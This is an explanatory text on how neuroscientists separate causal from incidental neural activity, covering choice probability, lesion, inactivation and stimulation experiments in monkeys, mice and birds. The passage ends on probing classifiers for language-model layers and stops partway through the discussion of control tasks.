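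A tuning curve measured during a task may reflect the animal's choice rather than the stimulus. For example, a neuron's firing rate could depend only on the upcoming choice, at 20 spikes per second before the animal chooses "right" and 10 before it chooses "left". If the animal chooses "right" on 5% of trials with strong leftward movement, 50% of ambiguous trials and 95% of trials with strong rightward movement, the neuron's average rates are 10.5, 15 and 19.5 spikes per second. These averages look like smooth tuning to the stimulus's direction of movement.

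Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, recorded from two brain areas, MSTd and VIP, while monkeys judged their own movement. Neurons in both areas had similar tuning curves during the task. When the researchers separated the influence of the stimulus from that of the monkeys' choices, they found that tuning in MSTd was mainly sensory, while choice signals dominated in VIP.

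### Choice probability

Choice probability, the measure from the two-unit toy system, separates a neuron's relation to the choice from its relation to the stimulus. Let r₊ and r₋ be the neuron's responses on two random trials with the same stimulus, one on which the animal chose the neuron's preferred option and one on which it chose the other. Then

CP = P(r₊ > r₋) + ½ P(r₊ = r₋).

*Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions* describes an experiment that used moving dots that look like a rotating cylinder. Binocular disparity normally shows which way the cylinder turns, but at zero disparity the direction is ambiguous. A neuron that fired more for anticlockwise rotation also fired more, on average, on the ambiguous trials that the monkey then reported as anticlockwise.

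In *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996) had monkeys watch a cloud of moving dots and report its main direction. The firing of single MT neurons predicted the report even when the same stimulus was repeated, as Urai and Murphy (2016) recount in *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*. This was the first description of the effect.

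The effect is usually small, and choice probabilities below 0.6 are common. If the responses before each choice follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are d standard deviations apart, the choice probability is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A choice probability of 0.6 then corresponds to d = 0.36, and an observer who saw only this neuron's responses would guess the choice correctly 57% of the time.

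A neuron's choice probability may be above 0.5 because its spikes help drive the choice, because the decision feeds back to the neuron, or because a third factor influences both.

Britten and colleagues favoured the view that random fluctuations in sensory neurons influence the decision. This "feedforward" account explains why the correlation is weak, since each neuron supplies only a small part of the evidence. It also explains why neurons that are more sensitive to the stimulus tend to have higher choice probabilities, since a good decision should depend more on them. Stimulating MT shifts a monkey's reports of motion, which supports a causal role for the area. But silencing the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which also has strong choice signals, often has little effect on decisions.

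Yet a feedforward account does not imply that each neuron with a choice probability above 0.5 contributes. Suppose 1,000 neurons prefer the same option, and the animal chooses that option whenever their summed response is above average. If the noise in the responses is bell-shaped and ρ is the correlation between one neuron's response and the sum, then

CP = ½ + (2/π) arctan(ρ / √(2 − ρ²)).

If the neurons fluctuate independently, ρ is 0.03 and each neuron's choice probability is only 0.514. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they share inputs, ρ rises to 0.32 and the choice probability to 0.644. An additional neuron with the same correlation to the others but no connection to the decision would have a choice probability of 0.643. No realistic experiment could use this measure to distinguish it from the neurons that contribute to the decision, so *A micro-pool model for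 decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* treats a choice probability as only circumstantial evidence that a neuron takes part in a decision.

Nienborg and Cumming (2009) found evidence for feedback in V2, an early visual area. Their monkeys judged the depth of a stimulus that varied randomly from moment to moment, so the researchers could measure how much the stimulus at each moment influenced the choice. If V2 activity predicted choices only because it affected them, it should have predicted them best when the stimulus had the most influence. Instead, as a trial went on, the influence of the stimulus fell while the choice-related activity grew. This would be expected if the animal settled on an answer early and the decision then altered V2's responses, much as attention does.

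A meta-analysis also counts against a purely feedforward account. In *Reassessing Choice Probability*, Pletenev, Born and colleagues (2026) combined 150 estimates from 59 studies of macaques. They confirmed that choice probability rises with a neuron's sensitivity. After they adjusted for sensitivity, choice probability was remarkably consistent across tasks and areas, although it was lower in the primary visual cortex. It also depended on stimulus duration, which they take as evidence for substantial feedback and recurrent processing. The relation with sensitivity fits either a feedforward or a feedback account, because feedback that targets the neurons most relevant to a task would also produce it.

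### Silencing spikes while recording their input

In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by measuring choice signals before and after they silenced the neurons at the recording site. They could make the second measurement because an electrode also picks up the *local field potential*, which persists when the local neurons stop spiking. This is a fluctuating voltage that reflects the combined activity of many nearby cells, including the signals they receive from elsewhere.

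Hou and colleagues reanalysed data from four macaques. Two had judged the direction of moving dots while the researchers recorded from MT, and two had judged whether a pattern was circular or radial while they recorded from V4, an area involved in recognising form. Each of the 14 sessions included trials before and after an injection of muscimol, a drug that activates receptors for the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. The drug abolished detectable spikes at the electrode and reduced the field potential's response to the stimulus by an average of 76%.

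The monkeys' performance also got worse, so both areas were causally relevant to their tasks. Accuracy can affect choice probability, so the researchers kept it about equal by comparing harder trials before the injection with easier ones after it. They then calculated choice probability from the power of the field potential in different frequency bands, 50 to 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared.

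| Band and area | Before muscimol | After muscimol |
|---|---|---|
| High gamma (70–150 Hz), MT | 0.509 | 0.499 |
| High gamma, V4 | 0.532 | 0.503 |
| High gamma, all four monkeys | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz), MT | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| Low gamma, V4 | 0.535 | 0.524 |
| Low gamma, all four monkeys | 0.526 | 0.521 |

Neurons that do not spike cannot pass a signal to the rest of the brain, so the low-gamma choice signal that remained after the injection cannot have been due to local spikes influencing the choice. It must have come from elsewhere, perhaps as feedback from areas that form the decision. Hou and colleagues also consider noise shared with other visual areas, which might contribute to the decision. In that case the low-gamma signal would be a by-product of the process that leads to the choice.

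The loss of the high-gamma signal is harder to interpret. Hou and colleagues call it consistent with a causal role, but high-gamma power closely follows local spiking, so silencing the spikes would remove its relation to choice even if those spikes had only reflected a decision made elsewhere. The monkeys' poorer performance shows that the task depends on MT or V4, but it doesn't show that the particular fluctuations behind a choice probability of 0.521 had any effect.

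Hou and colleagues also report that a decoder could identify the stimulus from high-gamma activity about as well after the injection as before, which would mean that the drug blocked sensory information from leaving the area more than from reaching it. Accuracy hardly changed in V4 (62.6% before and 61.6% after), but in MT it fell from 56.6% to 51.9%, where chance is 50%. The drop in MT was not statistically significant, but with so few sessions, that is weak evidence that the information survived.

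All these effects are very small. On the usual scale, a choice probability of 0.521 would let an observer guess 51.5% of choices correctly. In an analysis that allowed for differences between monkeys, the effect of muscimol on high gamma differed between stages of the trial with only marginal significance (p = 0.049). The method is also unusual. Hou and colleagues describe subtracting each choice's own median from its field-potential power and then rescaling the power separately for each choice. This removes the difference in average response that a choice probability normally measures and leaves differences in the shape of the two distributions, so the values are difficult to compare with those from spikes.

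The results for slower rhythms, at 5 to 30 Hz, differed between monkeys. Hou and colleagues looked at the 300 milliseconds before the stimulus appeared, when the monkeys had no evidence to process. In three of the four monkeys, choice probability was higher if the previous trial had gone unrewarded. In one monkey, it was 0.522 after an unrewarded trial and 0.487 after a rewarded one. The difference persisted without local spikes. The outcome of the previous trial seems to have been a third factor that affected both the rhythm and its relation to the next choice, possibly through arousal, though the researchers found no evidence for that explanation.

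### Choice signals across the whole brain

Researchers usually record from brain areas where they expect to find something. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience groups, instead had 12 laboratories train mice on the same task and place electrodes on a grid covering the brain. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) describe the results from 139 mice in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*. The 699 probe insertions reached 279 brain areas and yielded 621,733 units, many of which were mixtures of several cells. Of the total, 75,708 units passed the tests for well-isolated single neurons.

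A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. For a while the patch appeared on one side in 80% of trials, then on the other side in 80% of trials, so the mouse could also use its expectation of where the patch would appear. Trained mice chose correctly 81% of the time.

This high accuracy complicates decoding, because an area that contains only information about the stimulus will also predict most choices. Meshulam and colleagues therefore compared trials that had the same stimulus and the same likely side but different choices. In the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved, 4% of neurons fired differently before left and right turns. These neurons were most common in the hindbrain, midbrain, thalamus and cerebellum, including places that studies of visual decisions had largely neglected. Only 0.5% of neurons responded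 to the side of the stimulus in the first 100 milliseconds after it appeared. Signals related to movement and reward were more widespread, and wheel speed could be decoded from 163 of 201 areas.

Meshulam and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine from their data whether these areas make specific contributions to the decision. The signals might reflect decision-making, preparation for the movement, or *corollary discharge*, which is a copy of a motor command that the brain sends to areas not involved in carrying it out. But they also conclude that the map rules out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems serves the behaviour. The recordings don't support that conclusion, because choice signals would be just as widespread if a few areas made the decision and sent it to the rest.

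### Comparing the map of activity with the map of effects

The obvious test is to map where activity predicts behaviour and where silencing changes it. Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues did this across the upper surface of the mouse cortex in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* (2021). Their mice had to turn a wheel towards the higher-contrast of two patches, or keep it still if neither patch appeared. This design separates the decision to move from the choice of direction.

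The researchers imaged a fluorescent signal that follows the combined spiking at each point of the cortex, and also analysed electrode recordings from 5,898 cortical neurons. Visual signals appeared first in the visual cortex and then in the secondary motor cortex, a frontal area. Activity rose almost everywhere before a movement. It differed clearly between trials with and without a movement, but the imaging showed no difference in activity before left and right turns.

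For the second map, Zatka-Haas and colleagues used mice with light-sensitive inhibitory neurons. Shining a laser at one of 52 sites activated these neurons, which silenced the tissue around them.

| Area | Neurons responding to a patch on the opposite side | Neurons predicting whether the mouse would move | Effect of silencing one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | 25.2% | 2.8% | 35% shift away from the opposite side's patch |
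| Secondary motor cortex | 5.6% | 12.0% | 22% shift away from the opposite side's patch |
| Primary motor cortex | Few or none | 15.3% | No change in choices; peak wheel speed down 21% |
| Primary somatosensory cortex | Few or none | 20.1% | No change in choices |

The areas with the most neurons predicting movement were the ones where silencing had no effect on whether the mouse moved, even with a stronger laser. Silencing a site biased the mouse's choices between left and right in proportion to how well the visual stimulus could be decoded from that site. Brief laser pulses to the visual cortex no longer impaired performance after about 130 milliseconds from the stimulus's appearance, and pulses to the secondary motor cortex no longer did after about 174 milliseconds. Both times were close to when the area's visual signal peaked.

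Zatka-Haas and colleagues then fitted a model, using only trials without the laser, that predicted choices from a weighted sum of activity in the visual and secondary motor cortex. They simulated silencing by setting an area's activity to zero. The model predicted that silencing the visual cortex would make mice turn the wheel the wrong way more often, but that silencing the secondary motor cortex would not, and a further experiment found the same pattern. In this case, a model built from correlations predicted the effects of interventions, but the researchers had used earlier silencing experiments to decide which areas to include.

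The negative results are less secure than the positive ones. Each laser pulse silenced a small area on one side of the brain, so other areas could have compensated. The movement signal might also be so widely distributed that silencing one area makes no difference. Zatka-Haas and colleagues say that researchers would need to silence several regions at once to exclude these possibilities. The motor cortex may also control details of paw movement that their cameras could not detect.

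### The hippocampus and the learned blink

In a much older example, activity closely follows a learned response in a brain area that the response doesn't require. In *delay conditioning*, a rabbit hears a tone, and a puff of air strikes its eye before the tone ends. After many repetitions, the rabbit blinks at the tone. Berger, Alger and Thompson reported in 1976 that neurons in the hippocampus began firing more as the rabbits learned, and that their activity during a trial came to resemble the shape of the blink and rise slightly ahead of it. This is excellent evidence by the standards of a recording experiment, because the activity appears with learning, precedes the response and predicts its form.

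Yet Schmaltz and Theios had already found in 1972 that rabbits could learn the response without a hippocampus, and later experiments traced the essential memory to the cerebellum. Damage to the hippocampus does impair learning if a long enough silent gap separates the tone from the puff (*trace conditioning*). The hippocampus may therefore represent the relation between tone and puff in every case, while the blink depends on that representation only when the rabbit has to link the two across a gap. Whether the activity is epiphenomenal depends on the behaviour, and recordings made during delay conditioning could not have shown which tasks require the activity.

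### What recording alone can rule out

A signal that begins after a movement has started cannot have caused the movement. In the experiment by Zatka-Haas and colleagues, few cortical neurons distinguished left from right turns before the wheel moved (2.3% in the secondary motor cortex). Many more did so afterwards, with the proportion peaking 200 to 300 milliseconds into the movement. Averaging over the whole trial would have made the area appear to select the mouse's action. Given this timing, most of these neurons cannot have caused that choice, though they might still help guide the rest of the movement or influence the next trial.

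This argument requires knowing when the signal begins, rather than when it becomes detectable. A weak early signal may not reach statistical significance, or may come from cells that the electrodes missed.

Restricting the analysis to an early period can also rule out some explanations. Meshulam and colleagues looked for choice signals before the first detectable movement of the wheel, so those signals could not be responses to the wheel turning under the paws or the patch moving across the screen.

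Recordings can also show that a group of neurons carries too little information to explain a behaviour by itself. If the best possible decoder of the whole group does worse than the animal on the same trials, the animal must be using other information as well. This argument is hard to apply, because researchers seldom record a whole group and a practical decoder may not be the best possible one.

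Timing is much less useful for telling feedforward signals from feedback that arrives before the animal responds. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* reports that in one monkey, choice signals in V2 began early and stayed roughly constant, which suggests a feedforward contribution, while their time course in V1 suggested feedback. But feedforward and feedback signals can overlap in time. In the recordings by Hou and colleagues, the choice signal emerged on average 101 milliseconds after the stimulus in the high-gamma band and 110 milliseconds in the low-gamma band. This difference was not statistically reliable, and the researchers could separate the two signals only by silencing the local neurons.

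## Lesions, inactivation and stimulation in brains

Experimenters can intervene in a brain by destroying tissue, silencing it for a while or making it fire. All three methods can show that a part of the brain is causally relevant to a behaviour. They can also mislead, because disturbing one part of a brain disturbs others.

### How the methods work

A *lesion* is permanent damage. Cutting or sucking out tissue also severs nerve fibres that pass through it, so an animal may lose a function that the removed cells played no part in. Injecting a toxin that kills the cells at the site is more selective. Human lesions come from strokes, injuries and surgery. They are often large and differ between patients, and *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* notes that researchers almost never have measurements from before the damage.

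*Inactivation* silences tissue temporarily, so each animal can serve as its own control. Muscimol, the drug that Hou and colleagues used in MT and V4, works for hours and affects cell bodies but not fibres passing through. Light acts almost immediately on neurons with light-sensitive proteins. In *chemogenetics*, a virus gives neurons an artificial receptor, and a drug later activates the receptor to quieten them.

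*Stimulation* usually means passing current through an electrode so that nearby neurons fire. An electrode on the surface of a person's primary visual cortex typically needs 1 to 5 milliamps to make the person see a spot of light. Cicmil and Krug report that electrodes inside the cortex need 10 to 100 times less current, and therefore allow finer control over which neurons respond.

If a behaviour fails while an area is silenced, the behaviour depends on that area under the conditions tested, unless the intervention also impaired something else the behaviour needs. If stimulating an area changes a behaviour, activity in that area can influence the behaviour while the rest of the brain is working.

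### Comparison tasks and double dissociation

A loss of performance is hard to interpret without a second task for comparison. Neurons in two parietal areas, VIP and LIP, respond to the number of items on a screen, which suggests that these areas process number. In *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*, DeWind, Peng and colleagues (2017) silenced each area in two monkeys. The monkeys chose the group of dots with more red ones in one task and the group with the redder colour in the other. Silencing either area impaired both tasks to a similar degree. If the researchers had tested only number, they could easily have concluded that the areas were specialised for it.

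A lesion that impairs one task and spares another may not reveal a specialised area, because the impaired task may just be harder. Suppose two tasks draw on the same resource, and task 1 needs at least 80% of it while task 2 needs only 50%. Damage that leaves 60% will impair only task 1, but no amount of damage to this resource could impair only task 2. Researchers therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which one lesion impairs task 1 but not task 2 and another lesion does the reverse.

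Brain damage can impair the perception of one kind of motion but not another. In first-order motion, the moving thing is lighter or darker than its background, while in second-order motion, it is a pattern defined by some other property, such as contrast. Vaina and Cowey (1996), in *Impairment of the perception of second order motion*, describe a patient with damage beside the human counterpart of MT who had trouble with second-order but not first-order motion. Another patient, with damage centred on the earlier visual areas V2 and V3, had the opposite pattern. Both cases can't be explained by one kind of motion being harder to see, so the brain seems to process the two at least partly separately. The cases don't show where the pathways separate, though Vaina and Cowey thought it might be at MT or as early as the primary visual cortex.

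### Motion perception in area MT

Area MT is the strongest case in which interventions confirmed a function that recordings had suggested. In *A selective impairment of motion perception*, Newsome and Pare (1988) trained monkeys to judge the direction of a cloud of dots in which some dots moved together and the rest jumped about at random. The threshold was the percentage of dots that had to move together for the monkeys to choose correctly on 82% of trials. They then injected a toxin into MT on one side of the brain, in the part that responds to the dots' location.

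The next day, the threshold was three to eight times as high as before, according to a later summary by Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*. Thresholds on the other side of the visual field did not change, so the monkey had not simply become tired or less thirsty for its reward. It could still judge the orientation of faint, stationary stripes in the affected part of the visual field, so it had not gone blind there.

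*impaired visual motion perception in the contralateral hemifield* describes similar deficits in three patients with damage to the outer side of the occipital lobe. They had trouble seeing motion in the half of the visual field opposite the damage but could judge stationary stripes normally. Eight patients with damage elsewhere had no such difference between the two halves. But *The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* notes that damage to the posterior parietal cortex can also impair motion vision, so the deficit alone does not identify the damaged area.

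Newsome and colleagues recognised that the lesions did not show what MT contributes, since MT might only provide a steady input that keeps another area working, much as unit G did in the toy system. They therefore checked whether MT neurons carry enough information about direction to support the monkeys' decisions. In one recording, an ideal observer using a single neuron and an imagined partner that preferred the opposite direction would have had a threshold of 4.4%, while the monkey's was 6.1%.

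In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons in MT while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. Neighbouring MT neurons share a preferred direction, so a weak current can activate a group that all signal the same motion. On half of the trials, the researchers applied 10 microamps at 200 pulses per second for as long as the dots were visible. On those trials, the monkeys chose the stimulated neurons' preferred direction more often. A general change in input would not explain why the shift matched the neurons' tuning.

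*Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* reports a stimulation experiment in MSTd, the neighbouring area whose neurons Zaidel and colleagues recorded. Neurons at one site preferred both clockwise rotation and rightward movement. Stimulating that site made the monkey more likely to report "clockwise" when judging rotation and "rightward" when judging movement to the side. This is evidence against the possibility that stimulating MSTd pushes an animal towards a particular response without affecting what it sees.

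Stimulation can also test more specific accounts of what neurons signal. The rotating cylinder from the choice-probability experiments consists of two transparent sheets of dots that move in opposite directions at different depths. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* explains that only a signal for a combination of direction and depth, such as "rightward and near", should favour one rotation. Adding a signal for rightward motion at every depth should not, because the cylinder always contains rightward motion, and neither should adding a signal for nearness alone. Cicmil and Krug report that stimulation biased the monkeys' judgments towards the combination to which the stimulated neurons responded most strongly.

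A neuron's preferred direction doesn't fully predict its influence on judgments of direction. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* describes experiments at 102 sites in three monkeys. The effect of stimulation depended on how strongly the neurons at each site were tuned to depth, even though the monkeys only had to report direction.

MT is also not strictly necessary for judging motion. With daily practice, the first monkeys recovered within a week of a small lesion. A monkey that lost all of MT on one side had a permanent deficit, though it was smaller than in the first week. Newsome and colleagues inferred that pathways outside MT were responsible for some of the recovery.

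### Face perception and place cells

Brain imaging had not settled whether the fusiform face area contributes to recognising faces, because researchers could also decode faces from the cortex around it. In 2012, Parvizi and colleagues stimulated face-selective sites in this region in a patient who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The stimulation made the faces he was looking at appear distorted. This is evidence that activity in the region can affect face perception, but it does not rule out a contribution from the surrounding cortex.

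Other experiments have had mixed results. Cicmil and Krug describe one in which stimulation at two-thirds of face-selective sites either caused face-related hallucinations or briefly prevented patients from naming familiar faces. In another, stimulating the face area produced either nothing or a simple spot of light. Differences between patients or in the stimulation might explain the discrepancy. Earlier studies, which sometimes evoked complex images, generally used about 50 pulses per second, whereas more recent ones that evoked only simple spots used 200.

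*Place cells* are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Researchers had long proposed that these cells form a map that the animal uses to find its way, but the firing could have been a by-product of navigation. In 2020, Robinson and colleagues tested these possibilities in mice performing a spatial memory task in a virtual environment. They imaged hippocampal neurons to find the place cells for locations that mattered in the task, then used targeted light to activate those cells. Activating a small number was enough to bias the mice's behaviour.

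Selectively activating place cells links the change in behaviour to the cells' spatial preferences, whereas a lesion of the whole hippocampus could not have isolated their contribution. It does not show that the behaviour normally depends on the few cells activated.

### The dispute over area LIP

Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) respond before a monkey looks towards a particular part of space. When the monkey reports which way dots are moving by making an eye movement, the neurons' firing gradually rises if the evidence favours looking at their part of space, and rises faster if the motion is stronger. This rise closely resembles the running total of evidence in mathematical models of decision-making, so many researchers thought that LIP might compute that total.

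Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from MT and LIP in two monkeys and then silenced each area with muscimol. They described the monkeys' choices with the curve

P(choose one side) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α))),

where x is the strength of motion towards that side. The slope β measures sensitivity to the evidence, and α measures bias towards one side.

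| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with inactivation | 6 | 21 |
| Change in sensitivity | −68.5% | −3.7% (not significant) |

Silencing LIP, the area whose activity better predicted the choice, barely affected the choice. Based on the LIP figures, the true change in sensitivity was probably between a loss of about 9% and a gain of about 2%, so the experiment rules out a large loss but not a small one.

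The drug had clearly reached LIP. Electrode recordings showed that the neurons there had stopped firing. When the monkeys could choose freely between two targets, they also looked less often at the one on the side opposite the silenced LIP, as expected, since each hemisphere mainly serves the opposite side of space.

Katz and colleagues also looked for signs of compensation. Performance did not start low and then recover within a session, and the monkeys did not become more resistant to the drug across sessions. In six more sessions, both targets were on the side that the silenced LIP serves, which should have limited help from the other hemisphere, but performance still did not clearly change. The researchers suggested that LIP's decision signals might be feedback from elsewhere or a result of extensive training. They did not rule out that LIP contributes alongside other areas that can support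 the task without it.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, repeated the test in four monkeys and silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Three received muscimol, and the fourth had chemogenetic inactivation. All four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced tissue less often in the first 100 trials after the first inactivation (for the fourth monkey, after a high dose).

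In the sessions that began with a clear bias, the monkeys were right on about 60% of trials when the correct target was opposite the silenced hemisphere, compared with 80 to 100% when it was on the same side. This gap shrank over the next few hundred trials and had almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons remained silent. In the monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also became weaker from one session to the next. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that other parts of the decision network compensated, so a negative result from inactivation does not rule out a causal contribution.

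Some of the decline within sessions may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers selected sessions with a large initial bias, and part of a large bias is likely to be due to chance. Such an artefact seems unlikely to explain why the bias almost disappeared in most of these sessions. The decline across sessions is harder to interpret in one monkey, which received 45 microlitres of muscimol in its first session and usually 20 afterwards, so the later injections may have inactivated less tissue.

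Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that Katz and colleagues silenced only a fraction of the relevant neurons, so the rest could compensate faster. Consistent with this, a dose of 8 microlitres had no effect in one of Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys, and Katz and colleagues used 7.4 microlitres on average. But this was the monkey's fourth session, and its bias had already been shrinking. Katz and colleagues also found no relation between the dose and its effect on decisions.

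The tasks differed too. Jeurissen and colleagues varied the targets' positions from trial to trial, and they mention differences in difficulty. They also think the conspicuous moving patches in the earlier experiment may have discouraged monkeys from combining evidence over time, in which case LIP might not have been needed. Katz and colleagues saw no impairment with the standard moving dots either, but they used these in only two experiments.

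Even if the compensation account is right, it does not establish that LIP adds up evidence. Silencing LIP mainly changed the monkeys' bias, and its effect on their sensitivity was inconsistent. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that LIP in the other hemisphere also represents evidence for both options, so silencing one side might produce mainly a bias even if LIP adds up evidence. A bias would also arise if LIP only helped the animal select a side of space. Silencing both sides at once would better distinguish these two possibilities.

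LIP's contribution also depends on the task. In *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018) found that silencing LIP reduced free choices of the opposite side by 23 to 36% when monkeys responded with their eyes, but by only 11 to 12% when they responded with a hand. Katz and colleagues placed a choice target in the part of space affected by the silencing, and suggested putting the moving stimulus there instead. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* cites later inactivation experiments by Freedman and colleagues as evidence that LIP helps evaluate task-relevant stimuli.

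*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that silencing the *superior colliculus*, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, made monkeys take longer to decide, especially when the motion was weak. For the weakest motion, silencing delayed decisions about five times as much as it delayed simple eye movements. This is what one would expect if the monkeys needed more evidence before committing to a choice, which suggests that the colliculus helps end decisions.

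### When acute silencing exaggerates an area's role

Inactivation can also make an area seem more important than it is. In 2015, Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced an area that provides input to the song system of zebra finches, and the birds' songs immediately deteriorated. After permanent lesions of the same area, however, the songs recovered within days. Rats in the same study lost a learned movement sequence when their motor cortex was temporarily silenced but regained it after a permanent lesion.

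The finches' song was impaired because the sudden loss of input disrupted HVC, a downstream area that helps control song. Song recovered as activity in HVC returned to normal. Hu and colleagues write that acute interventions can disrupt downstream circuits rather than isolate local function. Clinicians have long recognised a related effect, *diaschisis*, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs a distant, intact part.

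Recovery alone does not show whether an area contributed to the behaviour before the intervention. Other areas may have taken over its function, as Jeurissen and colleagues propose for LIP. Alternatively, the area may never have contributed, and suddenly silencing it may have temporarily disabled the areas that did.

In a control test that Jeurissen and colleagues ran at the end of the experiment, two monkeys still strongly preferred a piece of fruit on the same side as the silenced hemisphere, even though their bias in the trained task had faded. A general recovery of downstream areas should have removed both biases, so compensation specific to the task is more likely. However, the researchers did not record from the areas that might have compensated.

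Researchers can test for compensation by also removing the area suspected of taking over. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes two monkeys with a lesion in the left prefrontal cortex. Correlations between activity in frontal areas fell at first, but were close to normal eight weeks later. After a second lesion at the corresponding place on the right, the correlations never recovered. This suggests that the right side had helped the network recover from the first lesion, although the evidence comes from correlated activity rather than behaviour.

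### Stimulating the wrong neurons, or the right ones unnaturally

An electrode or a broad beam of light activates many neurons at once, so any of them could be responsible for an effect downstream. Lepperød and colleagues simulated this problem and propose a partial solution. A neuron cannot fire again for a brief period after a spike. If a light pulse arrives during this period, the neuron does not respond, though its neighbours may. This happens almost at random from pulse to pulse, so it can serve as a natural experiment.

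Let p be the share of pulses after which the downstream neuron fires when the first neuron is able to respond, and q the share when the first neuron has just fired and cannot respond. Let r be the share of pulses to which the first neuron responds when it is able to. The estimated effect of the first neuron on the second is

β = (p − q) / r.

If r is 60%, p is 32% and q is 20%, the estimated effect is (0.32 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.2. If p and q are both 20%, the estimate is zero, no matter how strongly the light drives the downstream neuron through other neurons.

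Recent firing is not perfectly random, because it depends partly on the state of the network. The researchers therefore also corrected for activity before the pulse. In simulations, the combined method identified connections more accurately than standard correlation methods.

Current can also travel backwards along nerve fibres and activate areas that send signals to the stimulated site. Katz and colleagues use this to question an earlier experiment in which stimulating LIP biased judgments of motion, because the bias might have come from connected areas instead.

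Even when stimulation activates the intended neurons, it makes them fire in patterns they might never produce naturally. In MT, where neighbouring neurons have similar preferences, a crude pattern can still carry a meaningful signal. Cicmil and Krug suggest that later visual areas may need more complex patterns, which a single electrode cannot easily create. So a person may use such an area for vision even if they see nothing when a surgeon stimulates it. When stimulation changes perception, it shows that activity in the area can have this effect, but the brain may not normally use the activity that way.

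### Combining perturbations in mouse motor cortex

Combining several interventions can distinguish between explanations that would all fit one result. Li and colleagues (2016) studied how the mouse brain maintains a plan for a movement during a delay. In their task, mice had to remember which movement to make, and the activity of neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a frontal area on both sides of the brain, predicted that movement.

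Each hemisphere might maintain the plan independently, the two might depend on each other, or they might be linked backups. A further possibility is that a third area maintains the plan and sends it to both. In simplified form, these accounts predict different results for the plan-related activity:

| Account | Briefly silence one side | Briefly silence both sides | Cut the main connection |
|---|---|---|---|
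| Each side works alone | Silenced side does not recover | Neither side recovers | Both sides keep the plan |
| The sides depend on each other | Neither side recovers | Neither side recovers | Both sides lose the plan |
| A third area holds the plan | Silenced side recovers | Both sides recover | Both sides keep the plan |
| The sides are linked backups | Silenced side recovers | Neither side recovers | Both sides keep the plan |

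When Li and colleagues silenced one side for part of the delay, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the correct movement. This counts against the first two accounts, but a third area could still have restored the plan. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover by the end of the delay, so it seems no other area could restore the plan in time. After they cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, each side could still maintain the plan on its own.

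Hu and colleagues interpret the silencing results as evidence for partly redundant modules, in which either hemisphere can maintain the activity and help the other recover. If researchers had silenced only one side and measured only the animal's choices, they might have concluded that the area was unimportant for planning. Silencing both sides would have corrected that mistake, but the one-sided test was needed to show that each hemisphere can restore the other's activity.

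## Probing classifiers in artificial networks

Engineers can read every unit of an artificial network exactly, on any number of inputs, so they avoid the blurred and partial measurements that trouble neuroscientists. Their measurements are still hard to interpret. The usual correlational tool is the probe, which works much like the decoders neuroscientists apply to patterns of voxels.

### How to train a probe

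Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a language model carries each word's part of speech. She runs labelled sentences through the model and records the layer's activations h for every word. The model's own weights stay frozen, so only the probe learns. A linear probe computes

P(y | h) = softmax(A h + b),

where A holds one row of weights for each possible label and b holds one constant for each. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Training adjusts A and b until the correct labels receive high probabilities, and the researcher then tests the probe on sentences that she held out.

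Held-out accuracy estimates how often a probe of this kind recovers the property from new activations, if the new text resembles the original text. A better probe might recover the property more often.

High probe accuracy can mislead researchers in two ways. The probe may have learned to compute the answer itself, from the identity of the words or from accidental regularities in the data. Or the layer may contain the information, but the network may not use it.

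### When the probe does the work

Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech. If a probe can identify each word from the activations, it could therefore memorise a tag for each word and score well, even if the network represents nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurate a probe can be through such memorisation. They randomly assigned one of 45 tags to every word in the vocabulary, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Knowledge of grammar cannot help with this control task. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

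They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that processes words in sequence. These are the results for its first layer:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

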